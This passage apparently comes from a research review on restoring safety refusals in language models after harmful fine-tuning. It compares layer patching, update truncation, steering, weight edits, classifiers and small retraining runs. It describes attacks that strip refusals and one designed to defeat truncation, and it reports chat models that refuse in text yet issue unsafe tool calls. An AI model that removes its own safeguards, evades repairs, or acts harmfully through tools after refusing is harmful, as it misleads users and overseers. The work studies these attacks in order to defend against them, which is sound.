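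In four models, removing the top two directions of the update restored refusal to between 76 and 100% for every number of harmful examples that had removed refusals. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%, but this also removes less of the update, so the control doesn't prove that the top two are special.

All of those attacks trained only the attention matrices, for three epochs. On Llama, the repair weakened under changes that any customer might make. When LoRA trained all seven matrices in each layer, the repaired model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 74% of the clean model's. Also increasing the training to eight epochs lowered it to 35%.

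An attack designed to survive truncation defeated the repair completely. After truncation, the model refused nothing, and Llama-Guard rated 94 to 98% of its replies unsafe. The attack had spread the update almost evenly over 16 terms. The two largest terms held 15% of the update's squared size, close to the 12.5% of a perfectly even spread, compared with about 60% in an ordinary five-epoch attack on Llama. A second attack that anticipated the repair worked less well, and truncation still brought refusal back to between 72 and 94%.

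Such cases can be hard to recognise from the update alone. Lee and colleagues built a detector for unusually even updates and set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary attacks, whose updates looked no different from harmless ones. Testing the repaired models on harmful requests would have revealed all 11 missed failures.

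Truncation fails when the damage doesn't have the expected shape. One-direction repairs carry a similar risk, and the success of Kabir and Tiganj's version depended on how the model had lost its refusals. Full restoration works whatever the shape of the damage, because patching at some layer always succeeds, even if it is only the last. But an attacker can make even the shallowest layer that works so late that patching there removes almost all of the fine-tuning.

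### Fine-tuning the model again

An owner may keep training a model after its repair, and a weight edit could then wear off. The best evidence on this comes from edits that removed refusals. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, weakened or deleted the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models with

W′ = W − a ddᵀW

where d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and a sets the strength. SPECTRA's edit has nearly the same form, with a plus sign and a filter. They then used full fine-tuning on one of two ordinary datasets and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts.

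| Model | Refusal before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning undid most of the edit's effect, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning barely changed the effect. The two runs used different data and settings, so the difference in results may not be due to the training method.

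Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, even when the refusals had fully returned, so the models must have recovered them by some means other than reversing the edit. An owner who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it still had its effect.

For a repair, training would have to push in the opposite direction. Most instruction data consists of helpful answers, and Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals with just 100 such examples. A repaired model could plausibly lose its refusals again while SPECTRA's edit remained almost unchanged. But the effect depends on the data. When Glass and colleagues gave unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning, average refusal rose from 90% to 94%.

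They also edited the same models to give shorter answers by strengthening a direction instead of weakening it, which is closer to what SPECTRA does. After supervised fine-tuning, three of the five models kept the full effect, but Qwen kept only 29% of it and SOLAR kept none. Little in the training data directly opposed short answers, so a strengthened direction can fade even without much training against it.

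None of these experiments retrained a model after restoring its lost refusals. A model with restored layers would probably be no harder to damage than the clean model, and the clean Llama model lost its refusals after five harmful examples. It might be easier to damage, because its upper layers have already learned to comply. Steering applied while the model runs has one advantage, since an operator can calculate a new direction after each round of training. An operator who still has the clean model can also repeat a patch, but may have to search again for the layer to restore.

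### Models that reason before they answer

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before their answer, and each token can influence what follows. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

| Reasoning the model sees | Steering during the answer | Requests it complied with |
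|---|---|---|
| Its original reasoning | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New reasoning, written under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning led toward refusal and counteracted much of the steering. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering supported compliance instead. After the steering stopped, that text alone led the model to comply with 48% of the requests.

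If the effect is symmetrical, a repair that starts only at the answer would have to counteract reasoning that already favours compliance, so steering toward refusal should begin with the first token of the reasoning. Lockstep patching should begin there too, because the clean model processes whatever text the damaged model has written. The last row of the table shows that compliant reasoning can make an otherwise unaltered model comply. After such reasoning, the hidden states copied from the clean model would contain a weaker refusal signal.

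Yang and colleagues tested one model and only steered it away from refusal, so this remains a prediction. The 39% is also the best result across all the layers they tried. SafeReAct shows that repair is possible in reasoning models, but its trained adapter changes the model during both reasoning and answering.

### Refusing in text and acting anyway

Many applications let a model issue tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, for example to place a trade or change a student's grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over to tool calls. They gave five ordinary chat models matched harmful requests with and without tools, and used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls.

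They then tried to restore the refusal signal. For each request, they set the hidden state's position along the refusal direction to its value in the matched chat without tools. Kabir and Tiganj's repair does the same, except that it takes the value from another model instead of another prompt.

| Model | Requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call | Unsafe calls the patch prevented | Unsafe calls that became safe calls |
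|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 10% | 34% | 6% |

The patch worked mostly by stopping the models from making any tool calls. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80 to 96% were unsafe. Ordinary steering had the same limitation. In Mistral and Llama, steering strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87 to 90% of harmless ones. Weaker steering reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without affecting harmless tool use.

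Two problems limit what we can conclude from the patch's failures. First, the requests with tools also used different wording and asked for particular tools by name, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Second, the refusal directions were questionable. They came from layers more than 80% of the way through each network, a region that Arditi and colleagues exclude, and only Command-R's passed the usual check for side effects on harmless prompts. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction made the model refuse more often. A direction from an earlier layer might work better.

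These models had no fine-tuning damage. If a clean model refuses a request in chat but carries it out through a tool, layer restoration will tend to restore both behaviours. Explicit safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, helped in every model Gupta and colleagues tested. Compared with neutral instructions, the rules reduced the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama. In Qwen, the share fell from 63% but remained at 39%.

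## What does the search for layers cost, and do cheaper repairs do as well?

An attack can change the depth at which restoration works, so each newly damaged model needs its own patching sweep. That would be a serious drawback if sweeps took a lot of compute, or if an operator could restore refusals just as well without one.

### Counting the work in a sweep

For their broad sweep, Lee and colleagues patched eight layers per model, used 40 harmful prompts and stopped each reply after 192 tokens. Both models process every token, so one sweep needs at most

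8 layers × 40 prompts × 192 tokens × 2 models = 122,880

single-token model runs. Replies that end early reduce this number, while reading the prompts and running controls add to it. Repeating the sweep with clean states from a harmless prompt, for example, doubles the count.

On one data-centre GPU, the 122,880 runs would take about two minutes at the hardware's limit, and perhaps ten with ordinary code. Lee and colleagues processed eight prompts at a time, which reduces the runs to 15,360 batches. Each batch requires reading the whole model from memory, about 16 GB for eight billion parameters, and a card such as Nvidia's A100 can do that roughly 125 times a second.

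A single model with clean lower layers and damaged upper ones gives the same replies as a full patch, and it needs one run per token instead of two. This halves the total to 61,440 runs. If the damage came from LoRA fine-tuning, the operator needs only one copy of the model in memory.

If refusal rises with depth, as it broadly did in the Llama sweeps, the operator can save more runs by testing a middle layer, discarding the half of the network that cannot contain the transition, and repeating. Five tests are enough to single out one of 32 layers. They take 5 × 40 × 192 = 38,400 runs, plus 7,680 to measure the clean model's refusal rate. This is still fewer runs than testing eight layers, and it finds the exact layer instead of narrowing it down to three. With only 40 prompts, though, a noisy score near the threshold could lead to a neighbouring layer.

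### Finding a direction is not clearly cheaper

Arditi and colleagues average hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. One pass over a prompt records its state at every layer and token position, so this step takes 256 passes. Selecting a direction takes far more. Llama-3 8B has 160 candidates, and each needs three scores measured on 32 prompts, which makes

160 × 3 × 32 = 15,360

passes, or 15,616 in total. These passes cover whole prompts, so they are not the same unit as the single-token runs above. If a prompt has 30 tokens, the model processes about 470,000 tokens, nearly four times as many as in the eight-layer sweep. But a GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together, whereas it has to generate a reply one token at a time. The search for a direction therefore probably finishes sooner, even though it involves more arithmetic.

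The operator also has to choose a steering strength by testing it on complete replies. Trying four strengths at eight layers on 40 harmful prompts takes up to 245,760 single-token runs, twice as many as the patching sweep. Checking for false refusals on 40 harmless prompts doubles that number. An operator who tests steering properly will therefore save little or no computation by skipping the sweep.

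### What each later answer costs

The search happens once per damaged model, but some repairs also add work to every answer.

| Repair | Work before deployment | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep patching with two models | Patching sweep | The clean model processes every token |
| Clean lower layers joined to damaged upper layers | Patching sweep | None |
| Rank-one summary | Patching sweep and a direction | The clean model runs up to the patched layer |
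| Refusal steering | Search for a direction, layer and strength | One vector addition per token at each steered layer |
| SPECTRA (a weight edit along the refusal direction) | Search for a direction, layer and strength | None |
| SLDR (an adapter on two layers, with a switch) | Layer test on the clean model, then training on 100 examples | Comparison of each prompt with stored hidden states |

For a busy service, the last column matters far more than the search. Over a million replies of 192 tokens, a second model adds 192 million single-token runs, more than 1,500 times the computation used by the sweep. Steering adds almost no computation, since it only adds 4,096 numbers during a pass through eight billion weights. But joining the layers into one model also avoids the second model, so steering clearly saves computation at run time only when compared with repairs that need clean states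 for each prompt.

### Searching inside the layers

Searches become more expensive when they look for components smaller than a layer. The researcher who copied 17 attention heads into a model that gave bad medical advice started with 1,008 candidates. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which makes 784 heads, and the researcher divided each layer's MLP into eight slices, which adds 224 more. The search narrowed these down in four steps:

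1. Calculate from the LoRA weights how much fine-tuning changed each component, and keep the 200 that changed most. This step doesn't run the model.
2. Copy each of the 200 from the clean model on its own, and measure how far it moves the damaged model toward the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only those that stand well clear of the rest (at least three robust standard deviations above the median).
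3. Test the remaining components on school science questions, to catch any that work by damaging the model.
4. Add components one at a time, starting with the best. Keep each one only if it improves the medical score and the science score stays within a set limit.

The 17 chosen heads moved the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components, so the selection was better than a random choice. But the first step's shortcut of keeping the components that fine-tuning changed most has little support. The rank correlation between how much a component changed and how much it affected behaviour was slightly negative (−0.167), so the first step may have discarded better components than it kept. Someone repeating the search could test all 1,008 components, but the second step would then need about five times as much computation.

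The fourth step nearly produced a false negative on Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher had tuned the limit on the science score for Qwen, and the same rule allowed Llama almost no change. The search therefore rejected nearly everything and stopped at five components, so the repair seemed not to work. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found one that let the search continue to 14 components, which restored most of the safe answers. Removing the limit gave the same score on a quick test.

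A component search can therefore fail because of a setting unrelated to where the behaviour is. Trying 13 settings also multiplies part of the computation, and picking the best one can make a repair look better than it is unless the final test uses new questions. A sweep over whole layers has fewer settings to get wrong.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching is a faster approximation to activation patching. It needs a score that changes smoothly with the hidden state, such as the margin between the refusal and compliance logits. Call this score m. If h is the damaged state at some layer and d is the difference between the clean and damaged states, patching changes the score by m(h + d) − m(h). Attribution patching estimates this as

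m(h + d) − m(h) ≈ d · ∇m(h)

where the gradient ∇m(h) gives the effect of a tiny change in each number in h.

For each prompt, the calculation takes one forward pass through each model and one backward pass through the damaged model. These three passes give d and the gradient for every layer, head and token position. Forty prompts therefore need 120 passes, whether the search covers eight layers or 1,008 components. Testing 1,008 components exactly, with one pass for each prompt and component, would take 40,320 passes.

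The estimate assumes that the effect of a small change scales up in proportion, which can be badly wrong for a large patch. Suppose refusal is measured by m = max(0, s − 4), where s is a state's position along some direction. The damaged state is at s = 2 and the clean state is at s = 7. Patching raises m from 0 to 3, but the slope at the damaged state is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 and the method would miss a patch that works.

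Averaging the slope over several points between the two states reduces this error. At 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6. Multiplying this average by the distance of 5 gives the correct answer, 3, but the averaging requires five times as many gradients.

Attention causes a similar problem when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change then barely affects the head, although a full patch might redirect its attention completely. Errors can also arise when a component affects the score in two opposite ways that almost cancel, because a small mistake in estimating either effect can hide or exaggerate the total. These problems tend to be worse for a whole hidden state than for a single head, because the patch is larger.

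No published study appears to have used attribution patching to repair lost refusals. It would add little to a search over whole layers, where exact patching takes minutes and can be scored on complete replies. A refusal rate counted over complete replies has no useful gradient, so attribution patching would need a substitute such as a first-token margin, which can improve while the model still complies. Attribution patching could be more useful for ranking 1,008 components, in place of the weight-change ranking, if exact patching then checked the best candidates.

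### Ten examples, or one

Retraining on a few safety examples needs no search. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 to 50 examples, and they describe a recovery run with five passes through the data in batches of eight. At those settings, 50 examples take 35 weight updates and 10 examples take 10, so the training may well be quicker than a sweep.

The 50-example recovery usually left other abilities intact. Across eight damaged versions of Llama and Qwen, MMLU scores rose by 0.4 to 4.3 points. But accuracy on the reading test BoolQ fell by 10.6 points in one Llama version and 13.0 in one Qwen version. Both had been trained on about 10,000 safety examples before full fine-tuning damaged them. Guo and colleagues mention the Llama drop as an exception and call the changes across both families minimal, but they overlook the larger drop in Qwen. They also did not measure false refusals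 of harmless requests, the most obvious risk of training a model on refusals alone.

Forcing every reply to begin with "I'm sorry" takes even less computation, and it stopped most of the harmful replies in the same study. But a service can't apologise at the start of every harmless answer, so it would need a reliable way to detect harmful prompts before adding the prefix. A detector that good could simply block those prompts. The prefix is therefore more useful as evidence that the model can still refuse than as a repair.

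*Safety at One Shot* reduces the training data to a single safety example. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair on 12 versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, all fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. On Llama, it reduced harmful replies on the BeaverTails benchmark from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Accuracy changed by less than two points in five of the 12 Llama versions, but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% in the one trained on science questions. Most of those questions have four options, so 18.8% is below chance, and the repaired model was probably refusing or giving answers in the wrong form rather than choosing badly. Aliev and colleagues ran this repair as a competitor to their own, and better settings might have avoided such failures.

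Weakening the whole LoRA update also needs no search. As a control, Lee and colleagues shrank the update to 8–17% of its size without changing its direction. This brought refusal back to 94–98% after the attack that had completely defeated their update truncation, but only to 48–78% and 28–70% after two ordinary attacks. Shrinking an adapter this much may also remove most of a useful skill it had learned, but the test did not measure this.

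### Examples and reminders in the prompt

In the medical-advice study, the researcher also put three safe example answers in the damaged model's prompt, which requires no access to the model's weights or hidden states. The model then gave 23 safe answers out of 36, compared with 27 after copying the 17 heads and 10 after removing a direction. A system prompt asking for caution also produced 10.

The gap between 23 and 27 could easily be chance. Putting examples in the prompt made good answers more common, but nine answers were still unsafe, compared with one after copying the heads, and that gap is less likely to be chance. The examples also lengthen every prompt, though a service can store the model's calculations for the fixed part and reuse them. The test covered only medical advice, so it doesn't show whether three example refusals would restore refusals of harmful requests.

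*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests another text intervention, applied while the model reasons. A separate model scores the safety of each reasoning step. If the score is too low, the system rejects the step and inserts "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again. The target models answer questions about images and text, and they had become easier to jailbreak after being trained to reason. For R1-Onevision, attack success on the Hades benchmark fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. Reported accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%.

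Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough. Retrying without the phrase was not enough, even with 20 attempts per step. Ghosal and colleagues needed no layer search, but the scoring model has to run during every answer. They also chose the phrase using 500 examples from the four benchmarks they tested on, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

### A classifier generated for each model

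HyperSafe leaves the damaged model unchanged and adds a small network that uses the model's hidden states to score how likely each prompt is to be harmful. If the score is above 0.5, the system refuses. Otherwise, the damaged model answers as usual.

To avoid training a classifier for every damaged model, Aliev and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights. They fine-tuned 18 models on different tasks and trained a side network for each, using about 7,000 harmful prompts along with prompts from the task. The hypernetwork learned to predict each side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average hidden states. For a new model, it needs 50 task prompts and less than a minute on one GPU. The side network adds 3 to 4% more parameters.

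The results below are averages over 12 tasks that the hypernetwork had not seen in training.

| Model and measure | Clean | Fine-tuned | One-example repair | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 54.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful replies on BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful replies on HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
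| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful replies on BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful replies on HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

Across three harmful-prompt benchmarks, average rates of harmful replies fell from 19–31% to below 1%. Average task accuracy changed by no more than one point, though it fell by about 3.5 points on each of two Llama tasks, news classification and general instructions. Harmful reply rates were also low in four fully fine-tuned versions of Llama, which used side networks generated for their LoRA counterparts.

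These results are better than any that layer restoration has shown on both safety and task accuracy, but the test was easier in two ways. All the models were fine-tuned on ordinary data, so none had been deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. The harmless prompts also came from tasks such as science quizzes, which look very different from harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues did not test harmless questions with alarming words, where conditional steering caused many false refusals. When they left harmless prompts out of one part of the hypernetwork's training, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9% because the classifier blocked too many ordinary prompts.

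Their comparison with Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier, is also less favourable to HyperSafe than it looks. They report a harmful rate on BeaverTails of 53.6% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But with no filter, even the worst fine-tuned Llama gave harmful replies to only 41.7% of those prompts. The Llama Guard figure must therefore count harmful prompts that it failed to flag, many of which the model would have answered safely. A fair comparison would put both classifiers in front of the same model and count harmful replies.

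A classifier that works from the prompt alone also leaves the model unrepaired, so any prompt that gets past it reaches a model whose lost refusals have not been restored. And anyone who has the weights can run the model without the side network.

### What would justify a sweep

A sweep that takes minutes is worth running even for a modest benefit. One alternative is to guess a layer. In the six models Lee and colleagues tested, average transition depths after 100 harmful examples ranged from 47 to 81% of the network, so a patch about 85% of the way up would probably have restored most of the recoverable refusals in all of them. Compared with that guess, a sweep would preserve the fine-tuning in about nine more layers of Llama, but in almost no additional layers of Yi-1.5-9B.

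Those extra layers matter only if they hold a useful skill that other repairs would lose. To justify the search, a restored model must keep more of that skill, or refuse fewer harmless requests, than the same damaged model retrained on 10 to 100 safety examples or placed behind a classifier. Searching for layers to retrain is harder to justify, because SLDR's adapter worked nearly as well at other layers.

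No published study appears to have compared restoring layers chosen by a sweep with these repairs that need less compute, on models that had learned both to do a useful task and to comply with harmful requests.
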